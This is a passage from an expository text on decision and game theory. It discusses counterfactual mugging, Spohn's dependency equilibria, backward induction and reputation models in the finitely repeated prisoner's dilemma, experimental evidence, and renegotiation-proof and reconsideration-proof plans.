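|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| After the scan, before she knows the result | Refuses | Agrees | Agrees |
| After she learns that it was tails | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

In the second row, the causal agent can no longer influence the simulation. A commitment would give her an even chance of losing $100, at an expected cost of $50, and would gain her nothing. The evidential agent still thinks that her commitment is a sign of what the simulation did, so she values it at $4,950. Once she knows that the coin landed tails, it can't be a sign of anything that would pay her. (These answers assume that the agent is sure she isn't the simulation herself. If she has doubts about that, she may also have reason to pay.)

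The objection to paying is that the agent knows the coin landed tails, that Omega will give her nothing, and that it won't play again. Unlike the one-boxer, she can't expect to receive a million dollars. Her payment only carries out a policy that would have made her richer if the coin had landed heads. She is like a homeowner who pays for last year's fire insurance after a year without a fire.

A defender can reply that a reliable insurer would have foreseen whether she would pay, and covered her only if she would. Over many tosses, agents who pay average $4,950 a game and agents who refuse get nothing. But among agents who have seen tails, those who pay are always $100 poorer than those who refuse. As in Arntzenius's baseball games, which agents do better depends on whether one compares everyone who plays or only those with the agent's present information. The average gives her an excellent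 reason to become someone who pays, but it is not a reason to choose as though she didn't know how the coin landed once she does.

Most of the other accounts give her less reason to pay. Under Gauthier's later test, she should refuse, because paying leaves her worse off than if she had never committed herself. A resolute chooser who adopted the plan before the toss should pay, since she foresaw that the coin might land tails. On Spohn's account, she should pay if she was already decided when Omega scanned her. Only the updateless agent pays without having made a plan or decision beforehand.

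### When the earlier standpoint is the ignorant one

An updateless agent can still use what she learns. Her policy can be to have treatment if the test is positive and go without it if the test is negative, just as in Good's theorem. Choosing the policy in advance gives the same result as conditionalizing first and choosing afterwards, as long as what she would do after one observation doesn't affect what happens after another. Counterfactual mugging violates this condition, because what she would do after tails affects what she gets after heads. In such cases, she has to act on credences she no longer has.

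It isn't obvious which earlier credences the agent should use. Suppose Omega uses an old football match instead of a coin. It would have paid her $10,000 if the Blues had won, as long as it predicted that she would hand over $100 if the Reds won. As a child she had never heard of the match and would have given each team an even chance, but she has since read many times that the Reds won. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 by the child's credences and is certain to lose $100 by the credences she had yesterday. A person has no obvious first state of belief, so "prior beliefs" could mean either. The further back she goes, the more offers she will accept because of ignorance she has since overcome.

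Fumagalli's globalists face a similar choice. They count everything an agent gets over "the whole problem", so they have to decide when the problem began.

McClennen and Gauthier give the ignorant standpoint less authority. Suppose the toxin agent learns at breakfast that she is unusually sensitive to the toxin, so that drinking it would be as bad for her as losing $15,000. As Verbeek explains, dynamic consistency is plausible only if the agent learns nothing unforeseen that would have stopped her from adopting the plan. A resolute chooser can therefore pour the toxin away. Gauthier sets aside most cases in which an agent changes her mind for good reason, but his test leads to the same result, because drinking would leave her $5,000 worse off than if she had made no commitment. If the illness were only as bad as losing $8,000, she would still be $2,000 better off, so on both accounts she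 should apparently drink.

Spohn's decided agent is in a more awkward position, because she has ruled out reconsidering. She can protect herself by deciding on a strategy that includes exceptions, but only for things she has thought of. Spohn says it is sometimes wise to settle a whole course of action at once, and sometimes wiser to settle only the first step and see how things develop. An agent who expects to learn a lot has reason to settle less, but in the toxin puzzle the agent gets paid only if she settles the matter tonight.

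None of these accounts can give the earlier standpoint authority just for being earlier. The drunk guest who decided at midnight to buy a sailing boat also has an earlier standpoint by morning, but hardly anyone thinks he should spend his savings on the boat. A resolute chooser has to explain why he may drop his plan when she must still drink the toxin. She can point out that he was drunk, but her own two standpoints are equally sober and well informed. The only advantage of last night's standpoint is that the $10,000 still depended on what she would decide.

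## Prisoner's dilemmas repeated a known number of times

In the toxin puzzle, a brain scanner checks the agent's intention. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the players only have to convince each other, and each can respond to what the other has done so far. Suppose Ann and Bob both know they will play exactly ten rounds, with the payoffs used before: 5 for defecting alone, 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 0 for cooperating alone. They get 30 each if they cooperate throughout and 10 each if they defect throughout. According to the standard argument, two rational players will get 10 each.

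### Working back from the tenth round

The tenth round is the last, so neither Ann nor Bob can reward or punish the other afterward. Whatever happened in earlier rounds, they now face a single prisoner's dilemma, so both defect.

In the ninth round, Ann and Bob can each work out that both will defect in the tenth. Ann would do worse in the ninth round by cooperating, and she could only make up for that if it made Bob more likely to cooperate in the tenth. Nothing can, so both defect in the ninth round too. The same reasoning then applies to the eighth round, and so on back to the first.

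This reasoning requires the players to know a good deal about each other. In the ninth round, Ann has to know that Bob is rational to be sure that he will defect in the tenth. In the eighth, she also has to know that Bob knows that she is rational, since otherwise he might cooperate in the ninth in the hope of influencing her. Each earlier round adds another layer of knowledge. Game theorists usually assume "common knowledge", which includes infinitely many such layers.

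The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the result in terms of subgame-perfect equilibrium, a pair of strategies that would be best replies to each other from any point in the game, even one the players never reach. The only such pair is for both to defect always. Other pairs are best replies only along the path the players actually take. For example, Bob might plan to defect unless Ann cooperates in the sixth round, a condition that makes no difference if she never does. But as *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* notes, all of these equilibria also lead to defection in every round.

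Ann may still feel that she should cooperate at the start to encourage Bob. Spohn explains that her cooperation can encourage Bob in the second round only if he then has a reason to cooperate, and his only reason could be the hope of encouraging her in the third. She would need the same kind of reason in the third round, and he would need it in the fourth. This continues until the tenth round, where both already know that the hope will fail.

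Some philosophers think the argument defeats itself. Suppose Ann and Bob have somehow cooperated for nine rounds. The argument requires each to expect the other to defect in the tenth, although neither has ever done so. Włodek Rabinowicz, among others, finds it unrealistic that each would still believe the other is rational after so much evidence against it. If Ann could make Bob doubt her rationality by cooperating, he might respond in a way that leaves both of them better off. The same assumptions then seem to imply both that she should always defect and that she would do better if she didn't.

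Spohn doesn't think this removes the problem. He accepts that backward induction works for perfectly rational players who know everything about each other. But he argues that if it can be rational for ordinary, fairly well-informed people to cooperate, ideal players should find it even easier, and a theory that treats ideal players as an exception is mistaken somewhere.

### From a trap to a change of utilities

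Spohn tries to justify cooperation by applying his ranking of decision situations to the later rounds. On his view, Ann can predict her later acts only by predicting the decision situations that will determine them. So to believe that her later acts will be correlated with Bob's, she has to believe that their later decision situations will be correlated.

Suppose Ann's possible situations in the second round differ only in her beliefs. She will treat Bob's choice in that round as independent of hers, so she would cooperate in some situations and defect in others only if her beliefs about later rounds differed. The same reasoning applies to the third round and each one after it until the tenth, when there are no later rounds for her to have different beliefs about. This is backward induction again, and Spohn concludes that Ann's later situations can be correlated with Bob's in the right way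 only if they also differ in their utilities.

He then assumes what he wants to justify, that Ann now believes their acts from the second round onwards are correlated. Suppose the chance that they do the same thing in any later round is 0.9. From her present standpoint, cooperating in the fifth round, for example, is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4.

She also foresees that in the fifth round she will fall into the perspectival trap of treating Bob's choice as independent of hers. If she then thinks he is equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating will be worth 1.5 to her and defecting 3. Spohn thinks she should rank this situation as inferior. In the relevant superior situation, an extra utility or disutility brings each act to the value it has under the correlation.

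| | Cooperating in round five | Defecting in round five |
|---|---|---|
| Value in the situation she expects to be in | 1.5 | 3 |
| Value in the superior situation | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Adjustment | +1.2 | −1.6 |

The result depends on how strong the correlation is. If the chance of a match is m, cooperating is worth 3m and defecting is worth m + 5(1 − m) = 5 − 4m. Cooperating is better if m is above 5/7, or about 0.71.

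So far, the ranking hasn't helped Ann. Her plan must still satisfy the consistency constraint, and in the fifth round her later self will still prefer 3 to 1.5. The dinner guest could order a cab once he saw that he would drive home drunk, but Ann has no similar option. In every plan that she can expect to follow, she defects in all the later rounds.

Spohn therefore adds a law of rational utility change. If an agent sees that she is stuck in an inferior situation, seeing this should move her into the superior one. Ann should come to value the two acts at 2.7 and 1.4, and still do so in the fifth round. Cooperating will then be her best option by her own utilities, so it satisfies the consistency constraint. If Bob is rational in the same sense, he will change his utilities too.

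The first round needs separate treatment, because Ann can't regard her present choice as correlated with Bob's. Spohn answers that what they do now may strengthen or weaken the correlation they expect later. Suppose that if Ann cooperates in the first round, both will expect a 0.9 chance of a match from then on and will cooperate, but if she defects, both will defect for the rest of the game. Defecting now gains her at most 2. Cooperating makes each later round worth 2.7 to her instead of 1, so two later rounds are enough to make up for that. Ann therefore has a basis for hoping to influence Bob, which she lacked before.

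Spohn says the same should hold for repeated Newcomb problems. He offers the argument tentatively and concedes that it may look cheap or miraculous.

### A belief that makes itself reasonable

The argument is openly circular. Ann's belief in the correlation gives her a reason to change her utilities, and changing them makes the belief reasonable. Spohn calls this bootstrapping. Such a circle needn't be vicious. If everyone in a country expects everyone else to drive on the left, they all have a reason to do so, and the expectation is correct.

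But the opposite expectation is usually just as stable, as it is here. Suppose Ann and Bob start out thinking the chance of a match is only 0.6. Even if they take the correlation into account, cooperating is then worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6, so both defect and neither has a reason to change. They would see nothing in the game to show they had made a mistake. Spohn says that rational players should start by believing in a strong correlation, which long cooperation will then confirm. Believing this would clearly benefit them, but that isn't evidence that it's true, and causal decision theorists don't usually let people adopt a belief because of its benefits.

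Long cooperation also supports only half of what Ann needs to believe. Her chance of a match covers two probabilities: that Bob will cooperate if she does, and that he will defect if she does. Nine rounds of mutual cooperation give her plenty of evidence for the first and none for the second. Suppose she is certain that Bob will cooperate if she does, and let d be the chance that he will defect in the same round if she does. Cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 5 − 4d, so she should cooperate under the correlation only if d is above 1/2. She may have good reason to think that he would retaliate in the next round, but he can't retaliate in the current one because he doesn't yet know what she has done.

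### Changing utilities by insight

Spohn's survey of other solutions includes a public authority that rewards cooperation and punishes defection. He objects that this changes the players' utilities so that they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, and so avoids the problem instead of solving it. His own law seems open to the same objection. If one adds 1.2 to Ann's payoffs for cooperating and subtracts 1.6 from her payoffs for defecting, she gets 4.2 by cooperating and 3.4 by defecting if Bob cooperates, and 1.2 by cooperating and −0.6 by defecting if he defects. With those utilities, cooperating is better for her whatever Bob does.

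Spohn sees the resemblance, but replies that in his account the change comes from the players' better understanding of their situation, so they need no police. This is an advantage if rationality requires the change. An opponent will say that the original payoffs were supposed to include everything the players cared about, and that Ann still gets a higher payoff in the tenth round by defecting. If she cares about the extra 1.2, she must have acquired a new desire, and her only reason was that it would be useful to have.

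Ann's new evaluation also has to move her to act, and the frustrated eater's evaluation may fail to do that. In *Strategic Rationality*, Spohn says that Ann's motivation should follow without difficulty, whereas someone about to drink a toxin has to make an effort. He doesn't explain why it should be easy for Ann. She has no craving to overcome, but in every round she can see that defecting would get her 1 or 2 more than cooperating.

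The new values of 2.7 and 1.4 are also the ones an evidential decision theorist would use in the fifth round. Spohn is a causal theorist, so he can't let Ann use the correlation directly when she chooses. He has her use it earlier to change her desires, and she then chooses according to the changed desires. Evidential theorists may wonder why she needs the extra step, and causal theorists may suspect that Spohn is still relying on the evidential calculation.

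### Why the argument doesn't stop at repeated games

Spohn's argument for cooperating in the later rounds of a repeated game seems to apply equally to a single dilemma that a player hears about in advance, though it is not supposed to justify cooperation there. Suppose Ann learns on Monday that she and Bob will play just one round, on Tuesday. She may believe on Monday that their acts will be correlated, and she can foresee that on Tuesday she will treat them as independent. She could then follow the same steps as in the repeated game, ranking Tuesday's situation as inferior and changing her utilities overnight.

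In his 1999 papers, Spohn reports that several people suggested this to him. He answered that in a single round, the independence of Bob's choice from Ann's looked unshakeable. He also said that nobody could check the suggestion until someone had worked out his proposal with formal rigour, which he called an urgent task. Without that work, it isn't clear how an agent should revise the correlation after each round, or what happens if two players assume correlations of different strengths.

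Spohn later changed his mind about the one-shot case, though not by completing the earlier argument. In the introduction to *Dependency Equilibria* (2007), he says he had long thought that theorists didn't need to reconsider this case, but had concluded that they did. The paper introduces a new kind of equilibrium, which he had first thought of 24 years earlier and put aside because he doubted it made sense.

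### Dependency equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose independently, and neither could do better by changing only her own strategy. Robert Aumann generalised this in 1974 to correlated equilibria, in which a chance device picks a combination of acts, each player privately learns her own part, and neither can gain by departing from it. In a prisoner's dilemma, if Ann's part is to cooperate, she still does better by defecting, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium, just as it is the only Nash equilibrium.

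Spohn changes the comparison. He starts with a joint probability distribution P, which gives a probability to each combination of acts. Ann evaluates each of her acts using the probabilities of Bob's acts given that she does it. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if, for every act a that has some chance of occurring and every alternative a′,

Σ P(b given a) × U(a and b) ≥ Σ P(b given a′) × U(a′ and b)

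where the sums run over Bob's acts b, and if the same holds for Bob.

In Ann and Bob's game, suppose each is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and they choose the same act with probability 5/7. Cooperating gives each an expected payoff of 5/7 × 3 = 15/7, and defecting gives 5/7 × 1 + 2/7 × 5 = 15/7. Neither act is better, so this is a dependency equilibrium. The expected payoff of about 2.14 is more than the 1 each would get from mutual defection.

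If Ann is certain to cooperate, the probability of Bob's acts given that she defects is undefined. Spohn therefore treats certainty as the limit of distributions that give every combination of acts a positive probability. Suitable distributions give nearly all the probability to mutual cooperation and most of the remainder to mutual defection. Given that Ann defects, Bob then probably defects too, so defecting is worth little more than 1 to her, while cooperating is worth nearly 3. Mutual cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium. So is mutual defection, because every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium.

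Spohn proves more generally that any combination of definite acts at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. He also gives a version of hawk and dove in which players with equal payoffs can get at most about 4.67 each in a Nash equilibrium, 5.25 in Aumann's correlated equilibrium, and 6 in a dependency equilibrium.

But some dependency equilibria are very bad. Suppose two partners would each rather go to a concert together than alone, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. In one of the equilibria Spohn lists, they always go to different concerts. Each believes that if she switched, her partner would switch too, so neither sees any point in switching. Judged only by the definition of a dependency equilibrium, this couple is as rational as one that always meets.

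The obvious objection is that players who choose at the same time can't influence each other, so an equilibrium in which each choice depends on the other seems to require a causal loop. Spohn answers that a correlation can also come from a common cause, and suggests that something may have shaped both players' decision situations and so linked their acts. For this he needs the reflexive models in which a decision can have effects besides the act. He says the players are free to break the link and defect, or to maintain it and cooperate. But if Ann can break the link while Bob maintains it, she gets 5, and a causal theorist will ask why she shouldn't. Spohn acknowledges that he has only indicated his defence.

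Spohn compares his proposal with a simpler argument by Lawrence Davis. Davis held that two rational people with the same evidence and preferences will choose alike. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would then either both cooperate or both defect, and since cooperation is better for both, both should cooperate. Spohn accepts the conclusion but thinks the argument skips a step, because two people who both defect also choose alike. His own definition doesn't require the players to be in the same position, but it also allows mutual defection, so he too needs a reason for them to settle on the better equilibrium.

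### The mathematics since 2007

Spohn warned that working out dependency equilibria "seems to be a messy business", because even with two players it means solving quadratic equations. In *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria*, Portakal and Sturmfels (2022) consider only cases in which every combination of acts has a positive probability. In these cases, an equilibrium is a distribution under which, for each player, all acts have the same conditional expected payoff. Multiplying out the denominators turns these conditions into polynomial equations. Portakal and Sturmfels named the set of solutions, including those that aren't probability distributions, the Spohn variety.

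For Ann and Bob, a distribution consists of four probabilities that add up to 1, which leaves three dimensions. Each player contributes one equation, so the solutions form a curve. For typical payoffs, it is an elliptic curve. With three players and two acts each, the solutions have four dimensions. The Nash equilibria in this region are the points at which the players' acts are independent, and there are usually only finitely many.

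A typical game has a few Nash equilibria and often infinitely many dependency equilibria. Portakal and Sturmfels also work through a short centipede game, in which two players take turns to continue or stop. As in the repeated dilemma, backward induction leads to a result both players would like to avoid. The players can choose from a surface of dependency equilibria, so the concept permits cooperation but gives very little guidance.

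Mutual cooperation with certainty is one of the cases that Portakal and Sturmfels set aside. In *Dependency equilibria*, Portakal and Windisch (2024) propose two definitions that cover such cases and give a condition under which an equilibrium consists of definite acts. According to *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025), not every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium under their slightly stricter treatment, whereas under Spohn's definition every Nash equilibrium is one in games with two players and two acts.

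Other work tries to reduce the number of equilibria by restricting which players' choices can depend on each other. In a conditional independence equilibrium, a graph shows which choices may be directly linked. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) presents these equilibria as intermediate between Nash's concept, in which choices are completely independent, and Spohn's, in which dependence is unlimited. *Game theory of undirected graphical models* (2024) includes a game in which some conditional independence equilibria are better for the players than the Nash equilibria. *The GameTheory package for Macaulay2* (2025) describes software for calculating with Spohn's equations.

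None of this provides the formal treatment that Spohn found missing in 1999. The mathematicians describe which correlations would be stable if players believed in them. They don't model a player who moves from one round to the next, ranks her later standpoints and changes her utilities, and they don't ask whether her belief in a correlation is reasonable.

### A small doubt about the other player

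Economists had already found a way to explain cooperation without changing the theory of rationality. In *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) dropped the assumption that the players know everything about each other. In the best-known version, one player thinks the other might always play tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous move.

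A simplified calculation shows how little doubt Ann needs. Suppose she thinks that Bob either plays tit for tat or always defects. She could defect in every round, or cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, switching to defection earlier if Bob defects.

| Ann's strategy | If Bob plays tit for tat | If Bob always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 14 | 10 |
| Cooperate until the tenth round, unless Bob defects first | 32 | 9 |

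By cooperating, she gains 18 if he plays tit for tat and loses 1 if he does not. Cooperating is therefore better if her credence that he plays tit for tat is above 1/19, or about 5 per cent. With a hundred rounds, the threshold falls to about half of one per cent.

Bob may be an ordinary player who wants as much as he can get. If he defects at once, Ann will defect for the rest of the game, and he will get 14. If he imitates tit for tat for eight rounds and defects in the ninth, he will get 8 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 30. So he has good reason to protect his reputation until near the end. Ann can foresee this and may want to defect before he does, so the full analysis is harder than the table. But because she is unsure what kind of player he is, they can't extend this reasoning all the way back to the first round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ann needn't have this doubt herself,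 since it can be enough that she thinks Bob may suspect her of having it.

On this account, Ann has no reason to distrust her later standpoints. She will learn from what Bob does, update her credences in the ordinary way and choose the best act each time. Her cooperation benefits her because it causes Bob to keep cooperating, so causal decision theorists have no reason to object. Both players finally defect because few rounds remain in which they could gain from further cooperation.

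Spohn regards the reputation model as perhaps the most interesting attempt to justify cooperation, but he isn't satisfied with it because he thinks cooperation should be rational without relying on anyone's actual or suspected irrationality. Kreps and his co-authors wanted to explain why people in experiments cooperate, while Spohn wanted to show that perfect players could rationally do so. Even if perfect players can't, the reputation model still works for other players.

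The two accounts also differ about the end of the game. A player who cares only about her reputation defects in the tenth round. A player who has followed Spohn's law still values cooperating at 2.7 and defecting at 1.4 in that round, so she should cooperate. Spohn regards a breakdown of cooperation in the final rounds as annoying but negligible, yet on his argument the players have no reason to defect then.

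### What people do in experiments

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andreoni and Miller, 1993) tested the reputation model directly by controlling whether subjects could build reputations and varying how likely they thought their opponents were to be irrational or altruistic. The subjects' responses strongly supported the model's predictions.

Backward induction suggests that people should learn to defect earlier as they gain experience, but later experimenters disagreed about whether they do. In some experiments, people seemed to learn to defect later. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 subjects and ran a new one with students at New York University. Each student played 20 or 30 games, each with a randomly chosen partner, and knew how many rounds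 each game would have.

The new experiment had four versions, which combined games of four or eight rounds with "easy" or "difficult" payoffs. If the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection is 1 unit, then with easy payoffs, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 unit more than cooperating would, and cooperating against a defector earns 1.42 units less than defecting would. With difficult payoffs, these differences are 2.5 and 2.83 units.

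Embrey and colleagues wanted to compare the length of a game with the value of trying to cooperate in it. They measured the latter by a threshold: how confident a player must be that her partner will cooperate until someone defects, before it is worth doing the same instead of always defecting. With H rounds, a temptation of g and a loss of l, the threshold is

l ÷ (H − 1 + l − g)

For Ann and Bob's ten rounds, g is 1 and l is 0.5, so the threshold is 0.5 ÷ 8.5 = 1/17. This differs from the 1/19 above only because here Ann cooperates in the tenth round too. The table shows the thresholds the formula gives for the experiment.

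| Version | Threshold | Cooperation in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult, four rounds | 0.85 | Fell quickly to about 20% |
| Difficult, eight rounds | 0.39 | Mostly 40–60% |
| Easy, four rounds | 0.41 | Mostly 40–60% |
| Easy, eight rounds | 0.19 | Rose to nearly 90% |

The two middle rows are the most informative. Students cooperated about equally often in the first round of the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game, as one would expect if they were responding to what cooperation might be worth. Many researchers had assumed that people cooperate more in longer games because it is hard to reason back through so many rounds. If that were the main reason, the students should have cooperated more in the eight-round game.

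With experience, most players settled on a simple strategy of cooperating as long as their partner did, up to some round, and defecting from then on. In the earlier and new experiments with games of eight or more rounds, fewer than half of players' choices fitted this pattern in the first game. By the last game, more than three quarters did in all but one version. The best reply to someone who plans to defect from the seventh round is to defect from the sixth, so this kind of strategy gives each player a reason to defect before the other, as in backward induction. In the easy game of eight rounds, the most common point at which cooperation broke down came about one round earlier for every ten games played.

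This also explains why earlier results seemed to conflict. Beginners often defect early for no clear reason, and as they stop, cooperation in the first rounds rises. But cooperation also starts to break down earlier in the game, so the average level of cooperation may rise or fall.

The process can be very slow. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated much longer sessions. After 1,000 games of the easy eight-round version, the simulated players still often cooperated in the early rounds, though the rate kept falling slowly. In the other versions, cooperation soon fell below 10 per cent. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, had similarly found that cooperation in simulated evolving populations eventually died out but could flourish for long periods first. He also showed that the success of cooperation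 in Robert Axelrod's simulation depended on which strategies Axelrod had allowed. Spohn had cited Axelrod's tournaments to support the intuition that cooperation is rational, but they support it less if the players could not choose freely when to defect.

Simple kindness doesn't explain why people in these experiments who cooperate for several rounds hardly ever do so in the last one. Embrey and colleagues mention two other experiments, designed to distinguish reciprocity from strategy, which found that the motives were mainly strategic, and this fits the reputation model. But when Embrey and colleagues removed the most cooperative students from their simulations, cooperation unravelled only somewhat faster, so the presence of unusually cooperative people can't be the whole explanation. The reputation model, however, depends on whether players believe that such people exist, and that belief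 is harder to remove. Embrey and colleagues say they didn't design their experiment to decide between such theories.

In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021) asked players what they expected. Players predicted their partners' actions fairly accurately, although they were too pessimistic in the early rounds. They also expected cooperation to develop differently in games with a known end than in games without one. Their beliefs about each other's strategies varied widely, which is hard to reconcile with the common knowledge that backward induction assumes.

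Experienced players defect in the last rounds, so those rounds don't support Spohn's argument. He could reply that he was describing what rational players may do, not what students learn to do in an hour and a half. Even if a player accurately predicts what his partner will do, that doesn't show whether he thinks his choice is correlated with hers. To find out, an experimenter would have to ask Ann before the game how likely Bob is to defect in the tenth round if she defects, and how likely if she doesn't, then ask her again when the tenth round comes. If Spohn is right about the trap, Ann will give two different probabilities before the game and the same probability for both cases in the tenth round.

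## Repetition without a known end

Experienced players defect in the last rounds because they know which rounds are the last. Suppose instead that Ann and Bob don't know, and that after every round they play another with probability d. However long they have played, they face the same game as at the start, so backward induction has no known last round to begin from. Game theorists call d the discount factor. It can also represent impatience in a game that never ends, where a payoff one round away counts d times as much as the same payoff now.

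A plan may still give Ann and Bob worse prospects in a later round than they had in the first, but the later round is worse only in that sense. They will still be sober, remember everything and want the same things, so neither has a reason to distrust the standpoint they will then have. The difficulty is that nothing seems to stop them from starting the game again.

### Punishing for ever

Suppose each cooperates until one of them defects, after which both defect for good. To compare endless series of payoffs, one can take an average in which the present round has a weight of 1 − d and all later rounds together have a weight of d. Cooperating is then worth 3 to Bob. If he defects, he gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth

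(1 − d) × 5 + d × 1 = 5 − 4d

This is no more than 3 if d is at least 1/2, so the threat deters Bob if he is patient enough. It is also subgame-perfect, because once both are defecting, either would get 0 instead of 1 by cooperating alone.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubt that the players would carry out this punishment. After a lapse, Ann and Bob both expect 1 a round, and either could propose that they overlook it and go back to 3, which would be better for both. Farrell and Maskin find it inconsistent to assume that two people can sustain cooperation but that a single lapse would make both of them give it up. But if Bob expects Ann to overlook his lapse, he has no reason to cooperate, because he can get 5 now and 3 afterwards, which is better than 3 every round however patient he is.

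### Punishments that survive renegotiation

Farrell and Maskin call a plan weakly renegotiation-proof if it is subgame-perfect and never leads to a situation that is worse for both players than another situation the same plan could lead to. Permanent punishment fails, since both players get 3 a round before a lapse and 1 after it. A plan to defect in every round passes, because it offers the same prospects whatever has happened. (This is one reason for the word "weakly".)

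Someone who thinks that each later choice stands on its own can still let the past affect what she does now. Ann may judge her choice only by what she now believes and wants, but what Bob has done so far is evidence of what he will do next. A stricter view is that the past is over and should have no effect on what the players do now. Farrell and Maskin point out that this would rule out all threats, so repetition could never sustain cooperation.

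Cooperation can survive renegotiation if the punishment benefits the person who carries it out. Suppose that after Bob defects, he has to make amends by cooperating for one round while Ann defects. He gets 0 and she gets 5, and then both cooperate again. If he defects again instead of making amends, he has to make amends in the next round. The same rules apply to Ann.

Bob makes two comparisons. When both are cooperating, he can get 3 in this round and 3 in the next, or he can defect for 5 and then get 0 while he makes amends. After that, the two courses are the same. Cooperating is at least as good if

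3 + 3d ≥ 5

so d must be at least 2/3. When it is time to make amends, he can get 0 now and 3 in the next round, or refuse, get 1 now and then 0. Making amends is at least as good if 3d ≥ 1, which is true whenever d is at least 1/3. With a discount factor of 0.8, the prospects are:

| Situation | Average value to Bob | Average value to Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Bob has to make amends | 2.4 | 3.4 |
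| Both defect for ever | 1 | 1 |

Bob would like to skip the second situation, but Ann gains from it and will reject any proposal to go straight back to cooperating. *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (van Damme, 1986) showed that sufficiently patient players can use punishments that always benefit the punisher to sustain any feasible outcome, provided it gives each player more than the other could force on them. A review of the published version (1989) points out how odd the usual punishments were, since Ann would have reason to carry them out only because Bob, the original offender, would otherwise punish her for being lenient.

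The threshold of 2/3 applies only to amends that last one round. According to Farrell and Maskin, van Damme found that renegotiation doesn't raise the threshold in the prisoner's dilemma, so here it should still be 1/2. A small change to the plan shows how this is possible. After each round of amends, Ann and Bob toss a coin that both can see. If it lands heads, Bob makes amends for another round, and if it lands tails, both go back to cooperating. With d at 1/2, Bob's prospects when he starts to make amends are worth exactly 1 to him, as little as under permanent punishment, while Ann's are worth about 4.33 to her.

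### Where renegotiation gets in the way

The prisoner's dilemma is an unusually favourable case. In general, Farrell and Maskin's condition requires a pair of acts for punishing each player. The offender must get less than he gets under the plan, even if he makes his best reply, and the other player must get at least what she gets under the plan. To punish Bob, Ann defects while he cooperates. His best reply to her defection would get him 1, which is less than the 3 he gets under the plan, and she gets 5 when he cooperates.

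No such pair exists in a version of stone, scissors, paper in which a win gives 1 and a loss or tie gives 0. Players who choose at random average 1/3. They could get 1/2 each by taking turns to win, but no renegotiation-proof threat can keep them to this. To get 1/2 while punishing Bob, Ann would have to make one of her three choices at least half the time, and Bob could then get at least 1/2 by choosing whatever beats it. Farrell and Maskin also consider two firms that sell the same product and can undercut each other. Renegotiation-proof threats can hold the firms to the highest joint profit only if each gets at least about 32 per cent of it.

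Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) later found a mistake in the proof that the general condition is sufficient. They gave a counterexample to one of its steps and a correct proof under slightly stronger conditions. The calculations for Ann and Bob don't depend on that proof.

Players might also abandon their plan for a different one. Two people who always defect would presumably do this if they noticed they could cooperate and make amends for lapses. Farrell and Maskin therefore define a stronger condition, under which no situation in the plan can be worse for both players than some other weakly renegotiation-proof plan. Very patient players can meet it in the prisoner's dilemma by cooperating, but the two firms can't meet it. Farrell and Maskin concede that the stronger condition may be too demanding, since it lets players reject a plan in favour of one they would themselves abandon.

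All this assumes that once two players agree to start again, their original agreement no longer has any force. Farrell and Maskin report a different approach by Geir Asheim, in which either player can insist on returning to the original agreement at any time. Suppose the agreement punishes a lapse in a way that is bad for both players. If the offender proposed starting again without the punishment, the other player could pretend to agree, cheat in a way that hurt the offender even more than the punishment would have, and then appeal to the original agreement. Neither player would have done what the punishment required, so this would count as a simultaneous lapse, which goes unpunished under the agreement. The offender foresees this and doesn't propose a restart, although a restart would be better for both.

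Economists haven't settled on one of these definitions. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* describes a satisfactory treatment of renegotiation as a longstanding challenge.

### One person starting again

Someone who plans for herself has no second player who would gain by refusing a restart. Narayana Kocherlakota's *Reconsideration-proofness* (1996) adapts the idea to a single agent who lives forever and whose preferences shift over time, like those of Strotz's impatient agent.

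Suppose a woman can eat up to one slice of cake a day. Whatever day it is, a slice today is worth 1 to her, but she wants to eat none later. She counts a slice tomorrow as −1.5, a slice the day after as −0.75, and so on, halving each time. (These numbers come from applying a discount factor of 1/2 to an example in Nozawa (2015), *A Computation Procedure for Reconsideration-Proof Equilibria*.) Her options look like this on any day:

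| What she eats | Value to her that day |
|---|---|
| Nothing, ever | 0 |
| A slice today, then nothing | 1 |
| A slice every day | −2 |
| A slice today, then each day half as much as the day before | 0 |

She would most like to eat a slice today and start her diet tomorrow. Tomorrow she will want the same. If her choice today has no effect on her later ones, she will eat a slice every day, because eating one adds 1 each day.

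She might therefore adopt a strict rule: never eat cake, and give up the diet for good after any lapse. A slice today then means a slice every day, which is worth −2, so she abstains. The rule is subgame-perfect because, after a lapse, she expects to keep eating cake whatever she does today, so she may as well eat some. But the day after a lapse, following the rule means eating cake every day, which is worth −2, while restarting the diet is worth 0. If she knows she will restart it, the threat disappears and today's slice is worth 1.

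As Nozawa explains, a reconsideration-proof plan must meet three conditions. It must be subgame-perfect. The agent's prospects must have the same value to her at every stage, whatever she has done before. And no other plan that meets these two conditions may offer a higher value. The second condition is stricter than the one for two players, because after Bob's lapse one player can be better off and the other worse off, whereas for a single agent one of any two different values is higher, and she would always move to it.

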